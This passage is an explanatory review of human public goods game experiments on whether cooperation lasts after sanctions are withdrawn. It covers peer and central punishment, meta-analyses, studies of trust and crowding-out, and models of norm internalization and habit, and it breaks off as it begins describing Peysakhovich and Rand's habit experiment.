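# Whether cooperation lasts after sanctions are withdrawn: evidence from human experiments

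## The public goods game and how withdrawal is tested

Economists and psychologists usually study how sanctions affect cooperation by paying volunteers to play a game in which each player earns most by keeping their money, while the group earns most if everyone shares. The experimenter then adds a sanction, so that players who do not cooperate lose money or face disapproval. Cooperation usually rises. Some experimenters later remove the sanction while the game continues and record what the players do next. The players may keep cooperating, return to their old level of cooperation, or cooperate less than people who never faced a sanction.

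Enforcement is patchy or temporary in most places, so it matters whether cooperation lasts after sanctions are withdrawn. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) point out in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* that authorities often cannot set up strong incentives with complete monitoring, or would not want to.

### The game and its arithmetic

Much of the evidence comes from the public goods game. Each player holds tokens worth real money and decides how many to keep and how many to put in a shared pot, which benefits the group more than the contributor. Many later studies copied the version in Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose at the same moment. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, the contributor included, so that

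earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of the four contributions)

A contributed token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it up. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Now let one player keep all 20 while the other three contribute everything. The pot of 60 pays 24 to each player, so the three contributors earn 24 and the lone free-rider earns 44. (Free-riding means contributing little or nothing while benefiting from what others contribute.)

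Free-riding earns this player 12 tokens more than full cooperation, whatever the others do, because keeping 20 tokens saves 20 and forgoes 8. A player who cares only about money will free-ride unless the expected punishment, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds 12 tokens. A fine of 15 tokens is enough if it is certain, but at a three-in-four chance the expected punishment is only 11.25 tokens, so free-riding still earns slightly more.

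Once the experimenter removes the fine, the full 12-token incentive not to contribute returns in the next round. If cooperation continues, something other than the fine must be sustaining it.

### Why contributions decay

Without a sanction, people start out fairly generous but give less over time. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment. By the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from students who played the game in 16 places, from Boston to Muscat. Contributions without punishment fell almost everywhere.

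Conditional cooperation, a willingness to contribute that rises with what one expects others to contribute, is a better starting point for explaining why contributions decline than the idea that players gradually learn that free-riding pays. Learning cannot be the full explanation because contributions recover when a game pauses and restarts (the restart effect), and a break would not make players forget what they had learned.

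In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) measured how people's contributions depend on what others give. They asked 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. Real money depended on the answers. About 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more as others gave more, and 23 percent always entered zero. Another 12 percent gave more as others did up to a point, then gave less. The remaining 10 percent fitted no type. The same students also played ten rounds with changing partners and stated each round what they expected the others to give.

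It is easy to see how a few free-riders could drag such a population down. Conditional cooperators see low contributions, lower their own, and give the next round's conditional cooperators less to match. But Fischbacher and Gächter found that the decline does not even need free-riders, because most conditional cooperators match others only in part. Averaged over everyone, the tables come to

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others)

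If everybody follows this line and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions that start at 8 tokens fall to about 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1, and settle near 1.7. The real students' contributions fell more gradually, by roughly 0.64 tokens a round. The students revised their expectations slowly and gave somewhat more than their own tables implied.

This decay complicates withdrawal experiments. After a group loses its sanction, its contributions will probably fall from round to round, even if the sanction did its members no harm.

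### Peer, third-party and central punishment

Under peer punishment, group members sanction each other. In Fehr and Gächter's version, players see what each member contributed and can then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point removes a tenth of the target's income for that round, and the punisher pays one token for one point, 4 for three and 30 for ten. Three points would cut the lone free-rider's income from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 from cooperating, and the three contributors can impose them by spending one token each. Herrmann and colleagues used a simpler rule in which each token spent removes three from the target.

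Players punished readily, and more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average. In groups with fixed membership, a player who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points, well above the three needed in the example. Players who cared only about money would never spend a token on punishment, least of all to punish someone they would not meet again. Everyone would foresee this, so the threat of punishment would not deter anyone.

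In third-party punishment, an uninvolved person decides whether to punish. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, tested it in a public goods game with 280 students and found that it raised cooperation. But players may wonder why an outsider punishes, and a fine may lose its moral message if the person imposing it profits. An experiment in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* addressed this concern. Its 668 participants played twelve rounds, the first four without punishers. In the other eight, punishers could take money from players who were dividing a sum, and in half of those rounds the punishers earned a bonus for doing so.

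Under central punishment, a rule set by the experimenter fines players automatically, so no player has to punish another. The rule might, for example, take a fixed amount from whoever contributes least, and sometimes there is only a certain chance of detection. The 12-token calculation fits central punishment best because players can work out the expected fine in advance, whereas with peer punishment they have to guess how angry the others will get.

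### What sanctions achieve while they are in force

Balliet and colleagues pooled 187 effect sizes from 76 papers on experiments comparing punishment or reward with a control condition. They measured effects in *d*, the difference in average cooperation divided by the standard deviation. The effect of punishment was 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.80. If contributions follow a bell curve, this means the average player under punishment contributes more than about three quarters of the players without it. The effect of rewards was 0.51, which was not statistically significantly different from the effect of punishment.

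The effect varied a good deal around this average. Among studies that used Fehr and Gächter's procedure, it was 1.02 when groups stayed together and 0.37 when the experimenter reshuffled them every round. Peer punishment (0.78) looked stronger than central punishment (0.55), but the difference disappeared once Balliet and colleagues controlled for whether punishers had to pay to punish. The average effect was 1.27 in studies from Australia and −0.03 in studies from Russia.

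*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a newer and much larger meta-analysis, found a similar result. It covers 2,340 cooperation rates from 229,528 participants over six decades of research. Of the nine game features it examined, sanctions and communication raised cooperation most. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* puts the effect of a sanction at 0.310 on a log-odds scale (95 percent interval 0.156 to 0.463), plus a further 0.208 when groups stay fixed. In a group that would otherwise contribute half its tokens, a sanction would therefore raise contributions to about 58 percent with changing partners and 63 percent with the same ones, a smaller gain than the classic experiments suggest.

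In some places, sanctions fail even while they are in force. Peer punishment raised contributions, clearly or at least weakly, in 11 of the 16 student populations that Herrmann and colleagues studied, and made no significant difference in the other five. In some populations, players punished high contributors about as hard as low ones, which leaves little reason to contribute more. Higher contributions also don't guarantee higher earnings, because punishment destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the punished player. Alsobay and Rand (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 variants of the game with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent loss.

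So there is strong evidence, with exceptions, that sanctions increase cooperation while they are in force. But all these figures measure cooperation with the sanction in place or available, and a large *d* under those conditions is compatible with any result after withdrawal.

### Three withdrawal designs

The simplest test runs the game with a sanction and then without one. Fehr and Gächter did this in 1996 as part of a study with 112 students. Some sessions played ten rounds with peer punishment followed by ten without, and others played the two parts in reverse order. The students didn't know during the first part that a second would follow. When the experimenters reshuffled groups every round, contributions held at around 12 tokens under punishment, dropped in round 11, the first without it, and kept falling until they levelled off slightly below 2 tokens in round 18.

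This order provides no record of how the same people behaved before they met the sanction. Researchers can get this record by adding an opening phase without the sanction, so that the sequence is none, sanction, none. This makes the experiment longer, which gives fatigue, experience and the ordinary decay of contributions more time to affect the results.

Other experimenters impose the sanction in one game and then move the players to a different one where it does not apply, to test for spillover, an effect of enforcement on behaviour outside its reach. In *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions*, one member of each group had the sole power to punish, and the other members later took part in interactions that the leader did not oversee. Members whose leader had contributed more to the public good cooperated more afterwards. This finding concerns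 the leader's own example and does not isolate the effect of punishment.

### Three comparisons, and one set of numbers

In any design, the level of cooperation after withdrawal means little without something to compare it with. An invented experiment lasts thirty rounds, with a fine in the middle ten. The never-sanctioned control is a separate group that plays the same thirty rounds without any sanction. The figures are average contributions out of 20 tokens.

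| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned group | 8 | 16 (fine in force) | 8 |
| Never-sanctioned control | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The sanctioned group's contributions after the fine is withdrawn can be described in three ways, all arithmetically correct, depending on the comparison. They are half what they were under the fine, which a writer could fairly call a collapse. They are the same as before the fine, which is a return to normal. They are also twice the control group's contributions, which looks like a lasting gain.

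These comparisons answer different questions. The drop from 16 to 8 shows that the fine raised contributions while it lasted, which the meta-analyses had already established. The comparison of 8 with 8 ignores decay, because without the fine this group would presumably have fallen to 4, as the control did. Isolating the lasting effect of enforcement requires the control, so the after-effect is the difference in cooperation, after withdrawal, between sanctioned groups and never-sanctioned controls. Here it is +4 tokens. If the control had stayed at 10, the after-effect would be −2, and the same behaviour by the sanctioned group would count as evidence that fines reduce later cooperation.

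Fehr and Gächter's published averages allow a rough version of this exercise with real data. Among fixed groups, the four that had just played with punishment contributed about 7.4 tokens a round over their ten rounds without it, while the six that had not yet played with punishment contributed 7.6. With reshuffled groups, the two sessions that had already included punishment averaged 2.7 and 4.0 tokens, and the one session that had not averaged 4.5. So although contributions dropped at round 11, when punishment was withdrawn, its after-effect could be zero or mildly negative. The groups are few, and none is a proper never-sanctioned control, because the comparison players were in their first ten rounds and the others were in their second ten.

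When contributions are measured also matters. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, compared temporary monetary and non-monetary punishments and rewards with a baseline. Contributions did not return to baseline levels directly after any of the four incentives was withdrawn, and the remaining effect was stronger for rewards. This result describes contributions directly after withdrawal, and a group can keep an advantage for two or three rounds but lose it by the tenth.

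Researchers disagree about the sign of the after-effect. Some expect it to be negative, because people who cooperate under threat of a fine lose some of their own motive to cooperate. Others expect it to be positive, because enforced cooperation builds habits and norms that outlast the enforcement. A third view is that people respond to current incentives, so a fine stops mattering soon after it is removed and the after-effect is close to zero.

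## The view that sanctions weaken voluntary cooperation

The idea that incentives can damage goodwill is older than the withdrawal experiments. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss compared England and Wales, where most blood donors were volunteers, with the United States, where blood banks paid many of theirs. He found that the volunteer system did better on the quantity and quality of blood, and he concluded that a market in blood "represses the expression of altruism". In *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2009), Chen, Pillutla and Yao object that Titmuss did not clearly explain how payment would change an individual donor's mind.

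Researchers have since proposed two mechanisms. The first is distrust, in which people who see others cooperate under threat doubt that they would cooperate freely. The second is crowding-out, in which an external incentive weakens a person's own motive to cooperate. Either could produce a negative after-effect without the other. Conditional cooperators whose own motive is intact will still give less if they expect less from the group, and people whose motive has weakened may give little even when they expect everyone else to cooperate fully.

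### Distrust of others

When an action has several possible causes, people give each of them less credit. Psychologists call this the discounting principle. A driver who slows down beside a speed camera may be careful or may just want to avoid a ticket, and an onlooker can't easily tell which. Players who see others contribute under a fine can likewise attribute those contributions to the fine.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half the members of a large group are true cooperators, who always cooperate. The other half are opportunists, who cooperate with probability 0.8 under a fine and 0.1 without one. A player who knows these figures sees a stranger cooperate once. The probability that the stranger is a true cooperator is now

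0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × probability that an opportunist cooperates)

Without a fine, this comes to 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.91. With a fine, it is 0.5 / 0.90 = 0.56, barely above the player's initial 0.5. Even after five cooperative acts in a row under the fine, the probability is only 0.75 if opportunists decide independently each round, compared with 0.91 after a single cooperative act without a fine.

Once the fine is removed, the player should expect the stranger to cooperate with probability 0.92 after one unforced act of cooperation, but only 0.60 after one act under the fine. A conditional cooperator would contribute less in the second case, and others would respond to that lower contribution.

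The fine does keep players ignorant of each other's motives, but it does not make a player who reasons correctly from correct assumptions more pessimistic on average. Without a fine, 55 percent of strangers cooperate, which raises the player's estimate to 0.91, and the other 45 percent free-ride, which exposes them as opportunists and lowers it to zero. The average estimate is 0.55 × 0.91 = 0.50, the same as at the start. With the fine, 90 percent cooperate, but this raises the estimate only to 0.56, so the average is again 0.90 × 0.56 = 0.50.

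Average trust can fall only if players take the fine itself as a sign that others are less cooperative. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of group, one with 80 percent true cooperators and one with 20 percent, and authorities are twice as likely to fine the worse kind. A player who learns of the fine should lower the estimated share of true cooperators from 0.50 to 0.40 before anyone chooses. Seeing a stranger cooperate under the fine then raises the estimate only to 0.45, so the player trusts others less than at the start despite having seen only cooperation. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Galbiati and colleagues that fits this account: a sanction could act as a bad sign about other players when an informed third party had chosen to introduce it.

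### The "Removing the Sanction" experiments

In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006) developed a method they called "Removing the Sanction" to test whether enforcement damages trust. Participants make a decision with a sanction on free-riding in place, then decide again after the experimenter removes it. A comparison group never faces the sanction. In all three experiments, people who had experienced the sanction trusted their fellow group members less, and in particular were less confident that the others were internally motivated to cooperate.

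The effect on behaviour was narrower. Mulder and colleagues also manipulated participants' initial trust in each other, and found that the sanction reduced cooperation when that trust was high. That makes sense, since people who expect little from others have little trust to lose. Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer (2006), in *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, add that the harm depends on how far people trust the authority behind the sanction. But in their review of the removal experiments, Chen and colleagues report that trust generally fell, while participants cooperated no less after the removal than those who had never faced a sanction.

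Chen and colleagues suggest that this was because participants received no feedback about what the others had done. Participants therefore never saw any cooperation that they could discount. They must have either imagined that the fine was making the others cooperate or taken it as a sign that the group needed one.

A slightly earlier experiment suggests that the presence of a sanction matters apart from its effect on payoffs. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) asked 124 students at Leiden University to play a single round in what appeared to be groups of four. Each student held ten chips. If the group gave at least 30 chips in total, it earned a bonus of 60 guilders, split equally. Each chip a student kept was worth 1 guilder without the sanction, and 1.25 guilders minus a fine of 0.25 with it. The two versions therefore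 paid the same and differed only in whether the students saw themselves as subject to a fine.

The students then heard that their group had earned the bonus, that it had failed, or nothing about the result. They rated their support for using the fine in a similar situation on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had played with the fine supported it more, averaging 4.55 against 3.69. The gap was widest among students who had heard nothing (4.80 against 3.17) and almost disappeared among those who had heard that their group failed (4.53 against 4.33). Students who had played with the fine wanted to keep it whether or not their group had failed, while the others mostly wanted one only after failure.

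Some of this may be ordinary attachment to the status quo, which Mulder and colleagues had predicted. That attachment can't easily explain the students' forecasts. Students who had played with a fine rated a group's likelihood of earning the bonus without one at an average of 3.61 out of 7, compared with 4.28 among the other students. They were also more pessimistic about groups with a fine, at 4.34 compared with 5.39, a larger gap. Discounting alone would lower expectations mainly for groups without a fine. Pessimism about both kinds of group seems more consistent with students inferring that people who need a fine are uncooperative.

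Mulder and colleagues concluded that introducing a sanction can have irreversible consequences, because its presence creates a need for it. Their experiment supports this only as a claim about attitudes. Students gave about the same with and without the fine, 7.74 chips on average, which was close to an equal share of the target (7.5 chips). No student who played with the fine went on to play without it.

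### Fines, bonuses and a moral appeal

Chen and colleagues expected the lost trust to affect behaviour once players could see what others did. A player who saw a group member free-ride despite a sanction would have good reason to expect less cooperation without it. Their experiments therefore showed players what each group member contributed.

In the first experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in fixed groups of four. Each player received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally among the group. Some groups played five rounds in which anyone who contributed fewer than five points lost six, and others played five in which the highest contributor gained six. Both then played five more rounds without the penalty or reward, while control groups played all ten without either. Players exchanged their points for tickets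 in a lottery with cash prizes.

Chen and colleagues analysed the fine and bonus groups together. Average contributions in these groups fell from 5.55 points out of 10 with the incentive to 3.86 after it was removed, while the control groups gave 5.34 in the same later rounds. This after-effect of about −1.5 points is the clearest behavioural evidence for the view that sanctions do lasting harm.

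The analysis pools fines with bonuses, so it doesn't show what fines do alone. Judging by the reported statistics, there were only 12 control groups, and these were unusually cooperative, giving almost as much in their second five rounds as the other groups gave under an incentive. The significance test also adjusts for each group's contributions in the first five rounds. If the incentive raised those contributions, the adjustment makes the groups that had it look worse, because it compares them with control groups that reached the same level without one and would probably have stayed higher anyway.

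The second experiment, with 128 students at an American university, added an opening phase without an incentive. Chen and colleagues told the students that they worked from home for a company called Talking Fish and were translating a shipping firm's web pages into Hungarian. Each day for three five-day weeks, they divided ten hours between the shared project and their own work. An hour on the shared project earned twice as much as an hour on their own work, but all four group members split the proceeds.

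In the second week, some groups learned that the person who gave the fewest hours on a randomly chosen day would lose 25 hours' pay. Others learned that the person who gave the most would gain 25 hours' pay. A supervisor emailed a third set of groups to explain the dilemma and express confidence that employees would devote a fair share of their time to common goals. Each condition had eight groups. Management then cancelled the fines and bonuses for the third week. Students rated their trust in the other members at the end of week 2, on a scale from 1 to 7.

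| | Week 1 (hours a day) | Week 2, measure in force | Week 3, afterwards | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3.89 | 5.96 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Bonus | 5.00 | 6.12 | 3.50 | 3.09 |
| Moral appeal | 5.34 | 6.28 | 5.01 | 3.72 |
| Control | 4.89 | 4.58 | 3.03 | 3.34 |

The appeal raised contributions to about the same level as the fine and the bonus. In week 3 the appeal groups fell to slightly below their starting level, though their drop from week 2 was not statistically significant. Contributions in the fine and bonus groups, taken together, fell from 6.04 hours to 3.07. But the control groups had by then fallen to 3.03, so the after-effect was close to zero. Chen and colleagues call this an anomalous result that needs further examination. They also cite the sanctioned groups' fall below their own week 1 level as support for their view. But the control groups, which faced no sanction, declined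 by more over the same period (1.86 hours, against 1.38).

The comparison between sanctions and the appeal is suggestive but imperfect. The groups that received the appeal had started higher, and their lead over the controls in week 3 was only marginally significant. *What makes a sanction “stick”?* (2012) raises the further problem that Chen and colleagues announced the end of the fines and bonuses but apparently never withdrew the appeal, only stopped repeating it. A supervisor could hardly have cancelled it without implying that effort on the shared project no longer mattered. So the experiment compares an incentive that had ended with a message that employees had good reason to think still applied.

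The trust ratings fit the theory better than the contributions do. Trust was lower in the fine and bonus groups than in the other groups, and groups with more trust contributed more in week 3. Once Chen and colleagues took trust into account, the type of measure no longer made a significant difference. However, the significant gap in trust comes from a comparison with the control and appeal groups combined, so some of it may be trust that the email created rather than trust that sanctions destroyed. Because the sanctioned and control groups contributed the same in week 3, trust cannot explain a behavioural harm from sanctions here, though it helps to explain why the appeal succeeded.

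Posten and colleagues provide better evidence that beliefs about others matter when a sanction is withdrawn. They varied what participants heard when the sanction ended. Across their four main experiments, contributions were on average 25 percent higher when the experimenters said they were removing the sanction because they trusted people than when they gave no reason. Saying that they did not trust participants made no detectable difference compared with giving no reason, so people who hear nothing seem to assume distrust already. The groups compared here had all started with a sanction, so these experiments can't establish whether the sanction had made them more pessimistic than they would otherwise have been.

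### Crowding-out of a person's own motive

Distrust depends on what people expect others to do, while crowding-out concerns why a person cooperates. Economists and psychologists have explained crowding-out in several ways.

One explanation is that a sanction changes how people see the decision. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, found that a weak sanction can reduce cooperation because it leads people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. *What makes a sanction “stick”?* describes this as a shift from asking whether an action is acceptable to whether it is cost-efficient.

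On this account, the dangerous sanctions are the weak ones. In the standard public goods game, a player who thinks of contributing as a duty may never work out that free-riding gains 12 tokens. A fine of 15 tokens with a three-in-four chance of detection may prompt this player to calculate and then to free-ride, because the expected fine is only 11.25 tokens. The fine has replaced a moral reason worth more than 12 tokens to the player with a financial one worth 11.25. If detection were certain, the same fine would keep the player contributing even if it removed the moral reason.

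Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, offers a different explanation. It holds that people need to feel that their actions are their own choice. When a reward or threat feels controlling, people attribute the action to it rather than to themselves, and their own interest in the action declines. Mulder and colleagues extend the idea to sanctions in their 2005 paper, suggesting that a fine could "externalize" cooperation in the same way. Deci's early experiments, published in 1971, resembled a withdrawal design. He paid students to solve puzzles in one session, stopped paying them in the next, and observed how long they worked on the puzzles in a free period when they could do something else. Paid students tended to lose interest relative to students he had never paid.

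Findings from puzzle experiments may not carry over to public goods games, because people do puzzles for fun but contribute to a shared pot because they think it fair or kind, or because they want to match what others give. A fine might leave these motives unchanged, or even strengthen them if players take it to mean that free-riding is wrong. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts harm from incentives that people experience as controlling but allows that others can be harmless or helpful.

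In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012) bring these ideas together by arguing that incentives and people's values often interact. Economists commonly assume instead that the two simply add up, so that a fine increases cooperation by the same amount whether or not people care about each other. An incentive can reveal something unfavorable about the person who set it. For example, an employer who introduces close monitoring reveals a low opinion of the staff, who may then see less reason to be generous. An incentive can also suggest that self-interest is appropriate in the situation, or provoke people who dislike control. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish these responses to a current incentive from a slower process in which living under incentives changes the preferences that people acquire and carry into other situations.

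Crowding-out can also come from the mere presence of an incentive or increase with its size. The first possibility is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a player would give 8 tokens without a fine, that each token of expected fine adds half a token to the contribution, and that being subject to any fine at all removes 3 tokens' worth of goodwill:

contribution under a fine = 8 − 3 + 0.5 × expected fine

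In an invented example, an expected fine of 4 tokens reduces the contribution to 7, and an expected fine of 16 produces a contribution of 13. The contribution after the fine is withdrawn depends on whether the lost goodwill returns. The example ignores the usual decline in contributions over rounds.

| | Before | Fine in force | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fine of 4, goodwill returns | 8 | 7 | 8 |
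| Expected fine of 16, goodwill does not return | 8 | 13 | 5 |

The weak fine reduces cooperation while it is in force but does no lasting damage, whereas the strong fine appears to work until the experimenter removes it. Results under a sanction, whether good or poor, are therefore unreliable evidence about its after-effect.

Much of the evidence for crowding-out comes from periods when the incentive was in force. Tenbrunsel and Messick's business frame is one example. In another, *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* (2006), Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues gave people an alternative way to defect. When participants did not expect other group members to cooperate, the sanction left the group worse off. People had moved to a different form of selfishness, which is a serious problem for anyone designing a sanction but does not show that they had become more selfish.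 Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, cites a growing body of research in which devices for enforcing cooperation undermined people's intrinsic motivation, but for each case the question is whether anyone measured behaviour after the device was removed. The fine on late parents at Israeli day-care centres is well known partly because the researchers measured behaviour after the fine ended.

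Even a negative after-effect would not establish crowding-out, since distrust could also lower contributions. The experiments by Chen and colleagues do not directly support crowding-out because they measured participants' trust in others but not their own wish to cooperate. Chen and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results as showing that sanctions undermine "natural inclinations to cooperate".

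### A direct test against never-sanctioned groups

By the early 2020s, experimenters had fairly consistent evidence that punishment reduces trust, but very little that it reduces later cooperation. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023), in *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts*, point out that many studies that withdrew punishment found no significant difference in behaviour, with the work of Chen and colleagues as the exception. Their own previous experiment also found none. Groups that played five rounds without punishment, five with it and five more without ended up contributing about as much as groups that had never faced punishment.

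Mizuno and Shimizu thought the opening rounds might be responsible, because players who had first seen others contribute freely could credit them with goodwill and would keep trusting them after the punishment ended. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the incentive was present from the start, so players had never seen voluntary cooperation. The Bayesian example is consistent with this explanation, since the probability that a stranger is a true cooperator is 0.93 after one voluntary act of cooperation and one under the fine, but only 0.56 after the act under the fine alone.

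This explanation also fits Chen and colleagues' two experiments, since a negative after-effect appeared in the one that began with the incentive but not in the one that began with a free week. It implies that if punishment is present from the first round, groups should contribute less after its removal than control groups that were never sanctioned. Mizuno and Shimizu registered this prediction before collecting any data.

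Two hundred psychology students in Japan played online in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 points a round, and the group shared double whatever its members contributed. In the punishment condition, anyone who gave fewer than 10 points in the first five rounds lost 12 points automatically. Players did not know in advance that the game had two halves. Before the second half, players in the punishment condition learned that there would be no more deductions, while those in the control condition learned only that the same task would continue.

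| | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment, then none | 14.12 | 7.67 |
| Never-sanctioned control | 8.51 | 5.72 |

The prediction failed. Contributions nearly halved when the punishment ended, but the formerly punished groups still gave 1.95 points more than the controls. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it does not establish a lasting benefit. It still limits how much harm is plausible, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.78 standard deviations, and the lower end corresponds to a loss of about half a point out of 20. A negative after-effect as large as the one in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, which Mizuno and Shimizu put at 1.12 standard deviations, is far outside that range.

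The result also counts against the idea that early experience of unforced cooperation is what protects trust. The players in this experiment had no such experience and did no worse. The design of the fine may explain why. A selfish player would have given exactly 10 points, the minimum needed to avoid the fine, but the average was above 14. Fear of the fine does not explain the extra points, which group members could see in the feedback table after each round. A threshold fine may therefore let players show goodwill, which a fine on every token withheld would not.

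Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the sanction had little voluntary cooperation to damage, because the control groups in this experiment gave only 28 percent of their points in the second half, compared with 53 percent in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. Mizuno and Shimizu doubt that contributions were too low for a decline to be visible, but they accept that a more cooperative control group might have revealed one. Such a result would match the original removal experiments, in which sanctions reduced cooperation when initial trust was high.

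Chance could also explain this pattern. If the control groups happen to be generous, the after-effect will be more negative. With about a dozen control groups, as in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, chance could contribute a good deal. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to create high and low trust deliberately, assign sanctions at random at each level of trust, and follow behaviour over many rounds.

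Mizuno and Shimizu also suggest that punishment may reduce trust while strengthening the norm against free-riding. There is some evidence for the second effect. In three experiments reported in *Sanctions and moral judgments* (Mulder, Verboon and De Cremer, 2009), severe sanctions led people to judge rule-breaking more harshly than mild sanctions did, and to disapprove more of those who broke the rules. If players still hold such judgements after punishment is withdrawn, these could offset the loss of trust. Contributions would then end up close to those of the control group, even though punishment had changed what players thought of the rule and of each other.

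## The view that enforced cooperation becomes a habit or a norm

Mizuno and Shimizu suggest that punishment may strengthen the norm it enforces, which points to the more hopeful view that cooperation can last after enforcement ends.

People who are made to cooperate may come to believe that cooperating is right, or they may just start doing it without thinking. Those who have taken on a norm should object to free-riders and may pay to punish them. A habit alone gives people no particular reason to mind what others do, and it should fade once they have found often enough that free-riding earns more.

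### Why people would follow a norm for its own sake

People have internalized a norm when they follow it for its own sake, so that breaking it feels wrong even when nobody would notice or punish them. The review *How we learn social norms* adds that they keep to the norm when those around them don't, and react emotionally when others break it. It also suggests that an internalized norm could be one of the person's own values, a belief about what most people do, or a default for uncertain situations. If the norm is a belief about what most people do, it looks fragile after a sanction is withdrawn, since a few rounds of free-riding would change that belief.

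It is not obvious why people evolved to internalize norms, since someone who follows a rule at their own expense when nobody is looking earns less than someone who only pretends to follow it. In 2003 the economist Herbert Gintis proposed that a general readiness to absorb rules evolved because many of the rules a culture passes on, such as those about hygiene, benefit the people who follow them but are hard to work out alone. In his account, that readiness can also lead people to absorb rules that help the group at the individual's expense, provided the sacrifice is not too large.

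Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, used computer simulations to test whether a readiness to internalize norms could evolve from living in groups. Their simulated people repeatedly decide whether to join a group effort and whether to punish those who don't. According to NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute where Gavrilets works, these efforts pit the group against either nature or a rival group.

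Each person chooses whatever gives them the most utility, which combines material payoff with the value of following the norm. In simplified form, and with the symbols used in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, which builds on the same model,

utility from cooperating = (1 − η) × material payoff + η × v

Here η (eta) is the person's ability to internalize the norm, and v is the value the norm places on cooperating. A free-rider gets only the first term. If η is 0, only the material payoff counts, and if η is 1, only the norm does.

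At the start of the simulation, norms influence no one. Inherited differences in η then appear, and people who do better materially have more offspring. The satisfaction of following a norm does not itself increase the number of offspring, so η can spread only if people who follow the norm, or their groups, end up materially better off.

This happened under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted punishing free-riders. Promoting only participation was not effective. A likely reason is that free-riders still benefit from other people's work under a norm of participation, whereas under a norm of punishment they are penalized, and people who cooperate without calculating avoid the penalties. Most simulated people ended up with intermediate values of η. Some runs also produced small minorities who would sacrifice almost anything for the group, or who were unaffected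 by norms.

The formula shows what would have to change for cooperation to survive the end of a fine. In the standard public goods game, free-riding gains a player 12 tokens. If v is worth 20 tokens and the player's η is 0.2, then without a fine the player weighs 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 against 0.2 × 20 = 4, and free-rides. An expected fine of 10 tokens reduces the first figure to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the player contributes. When the fine ends, the first figure returns to 9.6, and the player will keep contributing only if η has risen above 0.375, or v above 48 tokens.

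In the simulations, η changes only from one generation to the next, so they give no reason to expect such a change within one experimental session. They explain why people might be able to internalize norms, but not how fast a particular fine could instil one. In *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets (2021) models attitudes that change during a person's life and predicts that a group's average behaviour depends, in the long run, largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values that an outside authority promotes. If so, when an authority drops its fines but keeps promoting cooperation, only part of the increase in cooperation should disappear. That would fit the experiment by Chen and colleagues in which contributions held up best after a moral appeal that the supervisor never withdrew.

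### The social heuristics hypothesis

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues developed the habit version of this view, which they call the social heuristics hypothesis (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). They argue that cooperating usually benefits the cooperator in daily life, because other people can return favours, spread gossip or retaliate. People therefore come to cooperate by default, which saves them the effort of working out what to do in each situation. When cooperating doesn't benefit them, as in an anonymous game played once, they still think of cooperating first and have to deliberate to override that default.

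The hypothesis predicts that sanctions have a positive but temporary after-effect. A fine makes cooperation profitable, so players get used to cooperating. After the fine is withdrawn, they keep cooperating until they think it over or learn a new default from experience. The after-effect should be larger among people who rely on intuition.

### Habits formed in twenty minutes

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) ran the best-known experiment on this idea, reported in *Habits of Virtue*. They placed people in an environment that either rewarded or discouraged cooperation, then measured their generosity in games where they could gain nothing by being generous.

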